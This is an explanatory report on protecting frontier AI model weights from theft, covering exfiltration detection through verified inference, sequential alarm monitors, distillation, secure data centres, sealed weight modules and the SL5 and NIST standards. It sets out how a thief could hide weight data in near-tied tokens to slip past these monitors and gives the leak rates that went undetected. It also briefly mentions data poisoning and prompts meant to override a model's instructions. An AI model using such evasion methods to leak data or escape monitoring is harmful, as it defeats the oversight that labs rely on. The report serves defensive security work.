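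The team preferred a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy of the weights was in use. It can't stop a theft, but it could help a lab identify a stolen model and find the server it came from. The watermark remained fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. However, the team did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it, and the repair training in their own compression experiments was up to 800 times longer than the training in this test. The watermark is still worth adding because doing so took only a tenth of a second.

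### Checking that the answers are genuine

A lab can also reduce f by checking that the model produced the answers leaving its servers. Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) proposed an early version, in which a second model flags improbable text. This catches crude attempts, such as a long string of numbers, but a more careful thief can hide data in text that reads naturally.

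Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number, generated from a seed, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same token. If it picks a different one, someone may have changed the answer to carry hidden data.

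An honest server's output doesn't always match the check's, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks. The check therefore accepts any token that rounding could plausibly explain. It marks any other token "suspicious" if the model ranked it near the top, and "dangerous" if not.

This limits how much data a thief can hide. A token can carry no hidden data if the check would accept only one option, and one bit if it would accept two. In the experiments, the check would accept more than one option for about 2% of tokens. If each of those had two options, the thief could hide roughly 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with about 16 if the thief could choose any token in the vocabulary.

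On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, the check limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the information the text could otherwise carry. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit for any way of hiding data in the answers, so a real thief would probably be slower. The paper gives two false-alarm rates, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. For 500-token answers, that is the difference between about five false alarms per answer and one in every 20 answers.

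Checking an answer takes less computation than generating one, because the trusted server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of producing it token by token. The lab also needs to check only a random sample. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, 460 random answers have a 99% chance of including at least one. The logs must be complete, and the thief must not be able to predict which answers the lab will check, choose the random seed, or control the checking server.

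The same comparison also reveals ordinary faults, which gives a lab another reason to run it. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) could reliably detect a wrongly configured server from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens.

### When should the alarm sound?

The 2025 check scores individual tokens, but the lab must decide how many bad scores should trigger an alarm. If the threshold is high, a patient thief could stay below it by hiding very little in each answer. If the first dangerous token triggers the alarm, ordinary rounding errors will eventually set it off.

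Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up the evidence over many answers. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by:

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a chosen size, and 0 if it doesn't. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch. The monitor uses only earlier answers to set λ, the weight it gives to the next answer. On an honest server the multiplier averages no more than 1, so the score does not tend to grow. The full system averages seven such scores for mismatches of different sizes and sounds the alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long the system runs.

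The researchers tested the monitor on four open models, with 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 answers for each setting. It detected every theft by an attacker who didn't know the random seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on honest traffic. An alarm set to go off at the first token that the 2025 rule classed as dangerous missed this attack every time and went off on every honest sequence. Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended using their rule that way, so the result shows that a better alarm is needed but doesn't disprove their limit on leakage.

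A thief who knows the seed can make hidden data look like rounding errors by changing tokens only where they are nearly tied. The monitor detected this on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token in all 1,000 sequences. Without hidden data, that model produced about three times as many mismatches as Qwen3-32B, which made the leak harder to detect.

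If a token takes up four bytes, a leak of 0.030 bits per token is about 0.1% of the text. At a terabyte of text a day, a one-terabyte model would take almost three years to leak, or about 66 days with 16-fold compression. Those times assume that the thief controls every server and receives every answer, so a smaller operation would take longer.

The 1% guarantee also depends on the lab measuring q while it knows the server is clean, and measuring it again when the software or the mix of prompts changes. An intruder already on the server during the measurement could make the leak look normal.

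This research is a fairly productive example of a lab working with outsiders. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote the papers on checking answers and the one on compressing them, and several of the outside authors worked through MATS. In a year the group produced a method, public code and a successor that fixes a serious practical weakness. The 2025 paper thanks Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings", but gives no details of where it was implemented or how well it worked.

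### Ways around the limit

A limit on customer traffic does not stop someone from carrying a hard drive out of the building. The limit also has to cover every other connection, including the management network, backup systems and developers' links, or a thief could send the weights through one of those. Encrypting the weights while they are in use could prevent the thief from getting a readable copy, but only as long as that protection works.

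Small files are much harder to protect this way. Some organisations run a public model with a private add-on that adapts it to their work. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* puts such an add-on at 10 to 200 megabytes. A team of about 20 that sends out 0.7 gigabytes a day could lose it in 20 minutes to 8 hours. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a wireless device with tampered hardware could leak small models through a hidden channel within two hours.

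Passwords, encryption keys and short descriptions of training methods need even less room. At the 0.030 bits per token that the monitor missed, a 256-bit key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Rinberg and colleagues describe how a thief could use this to steal a whole model, by taking an encrypted copy of the weights from a backup service and smuggling only the key out of the main system. Backups therefore need their own limits, and keys need protection that doesn't depend on size.

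### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation avoids all these defences because the copier trains on the model's answers and never needs the weights. Each answer passes the check because the model really produced it, and the lab has agreed to send it. A million answers of 500 tokens come to only about two gigabytes. A limit low enough to stop that would also stop the lab from serving its customers.

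Someone who copies a model by training another on its answers gets less than someone who steals its weights. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the originals, and the copier also has to pay for the answers and for training the new model. But Rinberg and colleagues warn that large-scale querying can gradually reproduce much of a model's behaviour and reduce its commercial value. The American agencies' warning of September 2026 about six China-based firms suggests that some companies find imitation worth the cost.

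Labs have to make the answers less useful for copying or harder to collect. Rinberg and colleagues suggest limiting each customer's queries, giving customers fewer choices over how the model samples its answers, and revealing less about the probabilities behind each token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that Anthropic's main interface already withholds those probabilities and that Google is phasing them out for Gemini 3. Withholding them also blocks the method of reading hidden data that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, though a thief could use a slower one.

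Limits on each customer are weak if one company can open thousands of accounts, so Rinberg and colleagues also recommend identity checks for heavy users. A distilled copy can also help someone steal the original model. If the copy predicts the original's answers well enough, the person receiving those answers can more easily work out where in them a compromised server has hidden data.

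## Could purpose-built hardware and buildings hold out against a state?

Upload limits and confidential computing add protection to general-purpose machines. Two proposals instead start from scratch and build only what a finished model needs to answer questions. In August 2026, RAND described a whole building, the secure inference data centre (SIDC). Gekker and colleagues propose the secure weight module, a sealed device that stores and runs a model. Both are meant for SL5, where a leading state makes stealing the model one of its top priorities. RAND says the building is possible today with proven technology, while Gekker and colleagues think the device is probably several years from production.

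### A building that does one job

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer, of RAND, and Young show how a team can arrive at a design much like the SIDC. They began with the losses an owner could not accept, rather than listing attacks and adding a control for each. They then laid out the steps that turn a question into an answer, cut every step and feature they could, and defined what each remaining part must do and must never do. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside".

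The table gives their five main choices, with the likely gain and cost of each.

| Choice | What an attacker loses | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Work can wait or stop for a while | Emergency connections that engineers would otherwise keep open | Instant answers at any hour |
| Fixed software, no networking | Remote logins and malicious updates | New features, web search, agents' tools |
| Custom equipment | Flaws in features nobody needed | Cheap standard parts |
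| Restricted physical inputs | Chances to bring in tampered parts or disks | Quick repairs and upgrades |
| Very few staff on site | People to bribe or impersonate | Engineers at hand when something breaks |

RAND also divides the SIDC into separate "realms", so that breaking into one does not give access to the others. For example, the realm that receives questions does not need the weights, and the realm that holds the weights does not need to contact users directly.

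### One-way links

A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. A common type has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, with no return fibre. An attacker who takes over the computers at both ends still cannot reverse it, because the sensor cannot send light. The drawback is that the sender receives no confirmation of what has arrived, which ordinary internet connections rely on, so a diode has to use simpler methods, such as sending everything several times.

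*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes an extreme version of this idea, a terminal that runs its own model and can only receive data. The user sits at the terminal, so nothing has to leave over a network. A data centre has remote users, so it needs a second diode pointing outwards, and weights could leave through it.

RAND recommends that others now start on detailed designs, so the exact layout is still open. A question from a government analyst might travel like this:

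1. A gateway outside the secure area checks the analyst's identity and reduces the question to plain text of a limited length.
2. The gateway sends the text through the inward diode several times, without learning whether it arrived.
3. A small controller inside checks the format and puts the question in a queue.
4. The controller passes it to the accelerators, which hold the weights and run software that nobody can change remotely.
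5. The answer goes to a separate release controller. This removes everything except plain text, enforces a maximum length, and confirms that the answer belongs to a question in the queue.
6. The outward diode carries the answer to the gateway, which delivers it to the analyst.

The first diode only lets data in, and the second only lets data out. Malicious code could still enter through the first in a question and send pieces of the weights out through the second, hidden in the answers. The release controller and the capacity of the outward link therefore matter as much as the diodes.

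A site with few users can make that link very slow. At one kilobyte a second, it could still deliver about 43,000 answers of 500 tokens each day. A thief who controlled every byte sent would need almost 32 years to send a one-terabyte model, or about two years if they first compressed it 16-fold. A commercial service with millions of users could not run on such a link.

Data can also leave in the timing of messages or in their headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a gateway device that would erase these hidden signals, along with analogue ones. It is designed to check agreements between parties who do not trust each other's processors, so it uses passive optical splitters where it can. A similar device would suit the outward link of an SIDC.

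### What can be proved

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design obeys a stated rule for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. RAND wants such proofs for the protocols that connect the realms and for other components that need the highest assurance, using a method that extends from the first concept down to the circuits. For the release controller above, the rules might be that no answer exceeds a certain length and that nothing leaves without a matching question.

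These rules are simple, and a controller that does little besides apply them can be small enough to verify. According to Gekker and colleagues, an ordinary processor with billions of transistors probably cannot be verified. The practical approach is to put a few verified parts around the accelerators and the model, and to assume that an attacker might control everything in between.

In *flexHEG*, a talk on hardware security, Davidad cites HACMS, a DARPA project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that this works. DARPA showed that engineers could build systems with no exploitable software bugs, but a proof about software does not cover a chip that someone altered at the factory, or one whose power use reveals what it is computing.

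RAND's claim about proven technology is plausible for each part separately. Companies sell data diodes, engineers have verified small pieces of critical software, and governments have long guarded buildings. But systems often fail where their parts meet, and there is no public example of these parts protecting a frontier model together. RAND recommends prototypes before wider use.

### A sealed box for the weights

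The secure weight module would shrink the protected area from a building to a device. Even the best TEE depends on dozens of components, and Gekker and colleagues warn that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. Their module would have no operating system, no drivers and no general-purpose instructions. It would accept a prompt and return an answer, with no hardware command for reading out the weights.

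The model for this is the hardware security module (HSM), the kind of device that guards cryptographic keys.

| | HSM | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|
| Secret inside | Keys of a few kilobytes at most | A model of a terabyte or more |
| Work | A few fixed operations, such as signing | All the arithmetic behind every answer |
| Processor | A fairly simple cryptographic chip | The equivalent of a full GPU |
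| Output | A signature that reveals practically nothing about the key | Text that reveals something about the model |
| Status | Many products and decades of research | A proposal |

Inside the module, one area of memory would hold the weights, and the hardware would let it be written only once. A second area would hold prompts, intermediate results and answers. Fixed pathways between the two would let the chip use the weights in its arithmetic but never copy them into the second area. A separate monitor would raise a fault if it detected an invalid operation.

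The proposal puts both areas on the chip, but a frontier model is too big for that. Even counting the memory packaged beside it, a current GPU holds only a few hundred gigabytes, so a 3.6-terabyte model would need about a dozen GPUs. The seal would have to surround all of them, or the GPUs would have to encrypt everything they send each other.

If the weights sit in memory outside the chip, the module also has to encrypt them there and detect any changes. *SeDA* (2025), an academic accelerator design, reports almost no slowdown from checking for changes. Gekker and colleagues suggest keeping the total slowdown below 10%. They expect the new accelerator's design to limit its speed more than the security does. That seems reasonable, since a new chip would have to compete with years of work on commercial GPUs.

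The company Taalas already markets specialised chips for their speed. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), it builds a model's weights permanently into the transistors, and its chips produce about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU. Fixing the weights in the chip makes remote theft harder, but it is a poor fit for a sealed module because the factory must be given the weights, every new model needs a new chip, and no alarm can erase the weights from a stolen chip.

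### Why an accelerator is hard to seal

An HSM can sit inside a closed case wrapped in a fine wire mesh. If someone drills through the mesh, the device erases its keys. A large GPU turns more than a kilowatt of electricity into heat and exchanges huge amounts of data with its neighbours. Its enclosure therefore needs openings for coolant and many fast connections, any of which could let in a probe.

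*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work on a similar enclosure for the British research agency ARIA. The enclosure was meant to let AI developers prove to others how they use their chips. Petrie and Aarne say that an enclosure that shows signs of tampering afterwards is often enough for this purpose. A model's owner needs an enclosure that detects the attack and destroys the secret before the attacker reads it, because evidence of a break-in does not bring the weights back.

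The main American standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys is FIPS 140-3, whose highest level requires a device to detect tampering and erase its secrets. Gekker and colleagues call it a foundation but note that it was not written explicitly with state attackers in mind. They want a stricter specification that also covers attacks using electromagnetic signals and power measurements. They cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop.

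That estimate is weak evidence for the module's timetable, because it comes from a five-page chapter in a 2023 book on data protection and covers only one of the parts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers, still listed protection against state-level tampering as an open challenge.

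Guards might make the problem easier. *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, a forum post, describes keeping GPUs in something like a military base, where the enclosure would only have to slow an intruder down and engineers could open it for repairs. The post assumes that a thief would need months to make use of stolen GPUs. Stolen weights are useful much sooner, so the enclosure still has to hold until the guards arrive. But an enclosure that holds for minutes is far easier to build than one that has to hold for years, which is a good argument for putting the module inside a guarded building.

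### The missing interface

Nobody yet knows how to prove that a model's answers reveal only a small amount about its weights. Cryptographers spent decades designing operations that an HSM can perform for a stranger without revealing the key, but Gekker and colleagues write that "no equivalent body of work yet exists for AI inference".

Answers can leak information about the model in two ways. Compromised hardware might hide weights in them, which the module's fixed pathways are meant to prevent. Even unaltered answers reveal something about the model, which lets recipients imitate it by querying it, and sealing the module can't prevent that.

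Gekker and colleagues suggest some of the measures that labs already use against imitation, such as revealing fewer probabilities and looking for suspicious patterns of questions. The module could also withhold the model's written reasoning or add carefully measured random noise. Noise is the most promising route to a proof, because mathematicians can already calculate how much it hides, but adding enough of it might make the answers worse. The model's architecture may also have to change.

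A lab could use the module without this proof. The module would still stop a thief from copying the exact weights in an afternoon. The thief would have to imitate the model instead, which takes longer and usually gives a worse result.

### Factories, repairs and people

A seal also protects any flaw that a state planted inside the hardware at the factory. IAPS recommends that the US Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the use of Chinese components. This would help against one country's suppliers, but an agent at a trusted factory could still plant a flaw. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the designs of the security circuits so that outsiders can check them. Someone would still have to confirm that the finished chips match the published design, and opening a chip to check usually destroys it.

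Repairs create a similar conflict, because an attacker could work through any technician who replaces a failed part. Petrie and Aarne say a site could either allow regular maintenance or arrange its machines so that they keep working when some fail. A small SIDC could take the second option by installing spares and leaving dead machines in place until a planned shutdown. False alarms would add to the losses. If one module in a thousand wrongly disabled itself each year, a site with 10,000 would lose ten a year, although a module that erased only its keys could go back into service.

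Fixed software blocks malicious updates, but known flaws remain until someone physically brings a fix into the building. Updating the module's firmware would raise the same attestation problems as updating a TEE. Gekker and colleagues add that someone has to create, hold and replace the keys. The chip maker normally does this for TEEs, so a state that infiltrated the chip maker might not need to attack the lab.

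Having few staff on site reduces the number of insiders but does not remove the most powerful ones. The people who designed the release controller, approve updates or prepare the weights for loading may never enter the building. It would help to divide each of these jobs among several people, as labs already do with access to weights.

Neither proposal has a reliable cost estimate. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that their own hardware could add 1–2% to costs in ordinary circumstances before it became a significant burden, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from leaders. For a $10 billion cluster, these limits range from $100 million to $2 billion. A custom accelerator made in small numbers could cost far more per chip than a commercial one, so the first buyer would probably be a government or a lab protecting one especially dangerous model.

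Changing commercial chips would spread the cost but take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add security hardware to all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts.

### Training needs the doors open

Both designs protect a model only after training, and the properties that make them secure also make them unsuitable for training. A chip that allows a single write to its weights cannot train a model, because training changes the weights at every step. A training cluster also has to save copies of the model, so complete sets of weights regularly leave the accelerators. Engineers change the code often and examine the model's internals when something goes wrong. If a courier had to carry each change into a sealed building, research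 would become extremely slow.

A thief can therefore ignore the SIDC and attack the cluster where the model was trained. Any copy of the weights left there or elsewhere, perhaps on a researcher's laptop, is only as safe as the place that holds it. Moving a model into an SIDC also cannot undo an earlier theft. The building makes most sense for a lab that deletes its other copies or protects them equally well, and has good reason to think nobody has stolen one.

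Locking down research would affect people as much as machines, because a sealed chip would not stop a researcher from explaining a method to a friend. In a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways of attacking the most valuable training methods. They describe limits on remote work, travel and communication to protect these methods, and they expect some measures to need government help and years of preparation.

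Some hardware could still help with training. O'Gara and colleagues discuss accelerators that encrypt their connections to each other, which would protect weights and data as they move within a training cluster. Petrie and Aarne propose a guard processor on the accelerator's network connection that can inspect or block traffic. Either would leave researchers more freedom than an inference-only chip, and so would give weaker protection against misuse of a researcher's stolen account.

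### What exists, and what outsiders can build

No one has publicly demonstrated a complete SIDC or secure weight module, but researchers and companies have made some of the pieces. Gabriel Kulp, who co-wrote the workshop report with O'Gara, works with RAND to build and test prototypes of secure computing infrastructure, according to MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*. The SL5 Task Force's mock data centres are another place to try such ideas.

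At BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, researchers presented tests of a way to destroy a GPU when a sensor detects tampering. They used products that anyone can buy and suggested fitting the mechanism at the factory to protect chips in transit as well. A tamper response also needs a sensor that can detect a skilled attacker without being set off by an ordinary bump.

The company OPAQUE has published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that ties weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) noted in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips. The demonstration can show that the rules work as intended, but it gives little indication of whether an attacker could get around them on a real machine.

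Outsiders can do much of the remaining work without access to a lab. They can buy GPUs and try to break into enclosures around them, and they can build and verify a release controller. Petrie and Aarne think third parties may also be able to modify a network card to act as the guard processor. Changing the accelerator itself requires the manufacturer's help, because the designs are secret and the chip accepts only manufacturer-signed firmware.

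The missing interface may be the best project for a university. Researchers can measure how much an open model's answers reveal about its weights, then test whether adding noise or shortening the answers reduces the leak. The work would require expertise in hardware, machine learning and privacy, but not access to secret chip designs or frontier weights.

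## Who writes the security standards for AI data centres?

A lab that wants tamper-resistant chips or a shielded building has to tell the manufacturer or the builder exactly what it needs. With a shared security standard, many buyers can ask for the same thing, and an auditor can check whether they got it. IAPS found that no such standard existed specifically for AI data centres and recommended developing one in phases, starting with current best practice. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson still reported a lack of established standards and guidelines.

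### Why general standards fit badly

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre where one company trains its own frontier models. The standards included ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for American government systems. They work well in ordinary data centres but were not designed for AI training.

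The think tank found too little in general standards, for example, about protecting checkpoints, the full copies of a model that the software saves during training. These standards also concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, while most traffic in a training cluster flows between its machines. And the industry has no common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft or sabotage of a training run, which makes them harder to plan for.

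The think tank recommends supplementing the existing standards with an overlay, a document that keeps the original controls and adds guidance for a particular use. Without one, labs have to treat their clusters like ordinary data centres or invent their own rules.

### The SL5 Task Force

The most demanding overlay so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart leads. It started in March 2025 and had about 40 members when Thiergart described it in a talk that May. The Institute for Security and Technology, where it began as a project, has put the number at about 50. By March 2026 the technical side alone had 100 people, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

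A small core team does the daily work. Lab engineers, government security specialists and data centre companies develop the requirements in five working groups, covering machines, networks, software, supply chains and staff. A separate executive group of lab decision-makers, chip makers, data centre operators and officials advises on strategy and on what might stop a lab from adopting the results.

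The labs mainly contribute their staff's time and knowledge. The standard's acknowledgements list 19 people, including OpenAI's head of security and four people from Anthropic, one of them its deputy head of security. The list also includes former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, and Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA. Nobody on the list was working at Google, Meta or xAI at the time, but the list was unfinished and covers only people who wanted to be named. Being listed does not imply endorsement, and the document records no promise by any lab to adopt the standard.

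The group is also building a prototype data centre with frontier labs, according to a MATS notice recruiting research fellows, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*. Fellows may test the prototype's physical security and measure how much an air gap slows researchers down. That measurement could be the project's most useful result, because delay is labs' main objection to strict isolation and few public figures exist for it. The group has not announced any results.

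### A standard that starts with the slowest work

The Task Force published a preliminary draft of its standard, version 0.1, in March 2026. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, and covers 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families. Companies that already follow the catalogue can see what SL5 would add.

The draft is deliberately incomplete. It leaves most ordinary controls to existing government standards and covers requirements that a lab has to plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and a system for vetting staff. Shielding is one of these requirements. The racks that hold the most sensitive models must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, so that nobody outside can pick up what the chips are doing. The building also needs shielding and filtered power, which are far easier to include in the original design than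 to add around a running cluster.

The standard is meant to prevent theft and sabotage by attackers at RAND's OC5 level, and to keep systems available. Its main use case is a lab close to automating its own AI research, where the most valuable work happens inside the company. So the standard describes a private network for research and training, cut off from all outside networks. Within that network, smaller "weight enclaves" hold the systems that need direct access to the weights.

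Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to hold even if every theft attempt goes unnoticed, but they don't specify a rate. For example, a thief who compressed a 3.6-terabyte model 16-fold would need to send out 225 gigabytes. For that to take at least a year, the limit would have to be about seven kilobytes a second, or roughly 1,800 tokens of uncompressed text. Every researcher and AI agent outside the enclave would have to share that amount.

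A lab could stretch that allowance by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. It could also have the strongest model send out only a brief plan for an experiment, for weaker models outside to carry out.

A second control restricts the code that can run in an enclave. Someone has to test and cryptographically sign every program first, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. This would be a big change for researchers, who often work by trying something, looking at the result and changing a line. The standard does allow unreviewed experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the private network. That helps with smaller models, but researchers who study the protected model's internals would still have to wait for approval.

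The rules for staff may be even harder to live with. Every employee gets one of five sensitivity levels and fills in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

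Those areas include every room where anyone can use the private network, including offices in cities such as San Francisco. Taken literally, the rule would require a researcher at the second-highest level to have an escort at their own desk. A lab would have to put most of its researchers through the strictest vetting or hire many escorts. The next version will probably need separate rules for access to offices and access to the machines that hold the weights.

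Under the fourth control, the contract for AI chips should require each chip to have its own secure identity, resist tampering, encrypt its links to other chips and block the host computer from reading its memory. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory protection depends on the host's processor and NVIDIA does not promise protection against physical attacks. Before accepting a delivery, the lab would test a sample to confirm the features work.

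A chip maker has to include these features before it sends the design to the factory, so the lab must ask for them years before delivery. The lab may not have much bargaining power because, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes, few companies make this hardware.

### What the Task Force doesn't know how to do

One requirement is that all data from outside wait in a separate area until the lab has screened it for content meant to corrupt or hijack a model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The separate area still helps, because it stops data from bypassing whatever checks exist, but a lab could follow the rule perfectly and still train on poisoned data.

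Training across several sites is another problem. The rules forbid direct network connections between two weight enclaves and require any transfer above the outgoing limit to travel on encrypted disks. Ordinary distributed training might be impossible under these rules because it exchanges data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some forms of training could work with one exchange a day by courier. They ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough, even with two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers.

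Thiergart and colleagues also list who should certify a site as an open question. In government, an outside authority approves rooms for the most sensitive intelligence work, but the draft lets the lab's own security chief do it. Self-certification is a poor fit for a standard with so much emphasis on insider threats, and the case for outside audits is strongest here.

### NIST begins with supercomputers

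NIST's computer security division and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) produced the agency's draft, SP 800-239. The Trump administration's AI plan had called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

Guo and Tomlinson started from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers, which, like AI clusters, connect thousands of machines through a fast network and give them shared storage. NIST had published an analysis of the threats to these systems and an overlay for securing them, which it says the supercomputing community received well. In the new draft, Guo and Tomlinson use the same four zones (computing, storage, access and management) and look for places where AI data centres differ from supercomputers.

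The access zone differs most between supercomputers and AI data centres, because a supercomputer mainly serves scientists with accounts, while an AI data centre may answer requests from the public and from other companies' software. The AI data centre's gateway has to monitor for distillation and for prompts meant to override a model's instructions. The draft also classifies AI agents as insiders.

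Another gap is silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. At the scale of an AI cluster, such faults can spoil training data or a model. They could also make sabotage harder to recognise, because a slightly wrong calculation might come from a bad chip or from an attacker. Guo and Tomlinson also want audits to use automatic records of who used which data and when, because an inspection on a single day shows little about a system whose models and data change constantly.

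The recommendations are much less specific than the Task Force's. For example, Guo and Tomlinson say that some high-security sites can limit the rate of data entering and leaving, but don't say which sites or how to choose a rate. A company could hardly prove that it complies with advice this general. NIST presents the draft as groundwork for later guidelines, which an auditor could use.

The draft also covers only the computing environment. A related effort covers buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff. These are largely the subjects the Task Force put first because they take longest. NIST may produce useful advice for existing clusters soon, but a company designing a building now can't wait for guidance on the rest.

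### The July workshop and the comments

NIST held talks and breakout sessions on 22 and 23 July 2026, just before it opened the draft to comments. According to the agenda (NIST, 2026), Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay, and her colleague Luis Cosio presented AI705, which adapts the American rules for secure intelligence facilities to AI data centres. Other speakers came from RAND, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Qualcomm and the University of Bristol.

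The agenda listed no speakers or session chairs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or NVIDIA, though their staff may have attended or commented in writing. The labs have contributed to standards most visibly through the Task Force, and Thiergart and Cosio told NIST about that work.

The comment period ended on 25 September. Comments to NIST can be released under freedom of information law, which may discourage companies from describing their own weaknesses. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an early reaction from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by operators, customers and model owners, but puts more emphasis on the operators' duties. The firm encouraged companies to ask for flexibility. It advertises its help with writing such comments, so it has an interest in companies taking part.

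### A lower level, and a British programme

RAND is working on a standard for SL3. Jair Aguirre presented it at the workshop, but the agenda gives only the talk's title. An SL3 standard could be useful sooner than one for SL5, because outsiders already estimate that leading labs are at or near SL3. It would give weaker companies a realistic target and let stronger ones show that they had reached it. It would also fit the phased approach that IAPS recommends.

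In January 2026, the UK's science department, AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre announced a joint research programme in *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a government call for information. It listed eight possible research areas, including confidential computing, controlled links between networks of different trust levels, and detecting intruders on the fast connections between chips. Companies and researchers had until 28 February to reply in up to five pages.

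At least two organisations published their replies to the UK call for information on secure AI infrastructure, or summaries of them. HackerOne's was *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026). The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Securing the Agentic Future* recommended confidential computing, which is unsurprising because the Consortium is the technology's industry group. More usefully, it called for AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA to use a common format for attestation reports, which would remove some of the work of checking a cluster that uses chips from several makers.

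The government planned to use the replies to choose research priorities and design technical pilots. Later in 2026 it closed the science department and split its work among three others, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a package of measures from bodies including the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. The package included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). It is unclear whether the replies to the call influenced any of this.

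| Work | Author | Attacker in view | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard | SL5 Task Force (Thiergart and colleagues) | Leading states' top-priority operations | None | Version 0.1, with another version planned |
| SP 800-239 | NIST (Guo and Tomlinson) | A broad range, from insiders to states | Voluntary for private companies | First draft, comments closed |
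| SL3 standard | RAND | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, on RAND's scale | None | Presented in July |
| Call for information | UK government | Sophisticated attackers, and compromised agents | None | Closed to replies, research programme announced |
| Gap analysis | Foundation for American Innovation | Capable states and insiders | None | Published in February |

### How soon could a lab reach SL5?

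The Task Force wants frontier AI infrastructure to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, while *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues, gives a minimum of five years, which means 2031 at the earliest. The two groups have some connection, since the Task Force thanks Gil Gekker in its standard.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as finished. The Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5, meaning they could activate it within six months of deciding to. If the option exists by the end of 2028, a lab that chose it immediately would reach SL5 by mid-2029. If the option came a year later, the lab would reach SL5 by mid-2030, close to the five-year estimate.

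RAND considers its secure inference data centre feasible already, but it would protect only finished models. The Task Force also wants to protect training and daily research, which involve many more people and constant changes to code. A lab might therefore have SL5 protection for one finished model years before it could do all its research under the same protection.

For research, the date could depend on chips. If manufacturers began adding security hardware at the start of 2027, they would finish between 2028 and 2031 by Petrie and Aarne's estimate of one to four years. Both groups' dates fall within that range. Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable chips as an open question. The longer estimate looks safer for a lab that needs every requirement in place, because a delay in chips, buildings or vetting would delay the whole project.

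The Task Force's target has also moved slightly later. In May 2025, Thiergart spoke of creating the option within three years and hoped it would take less time. Ten months later, the written target extended to 2029.

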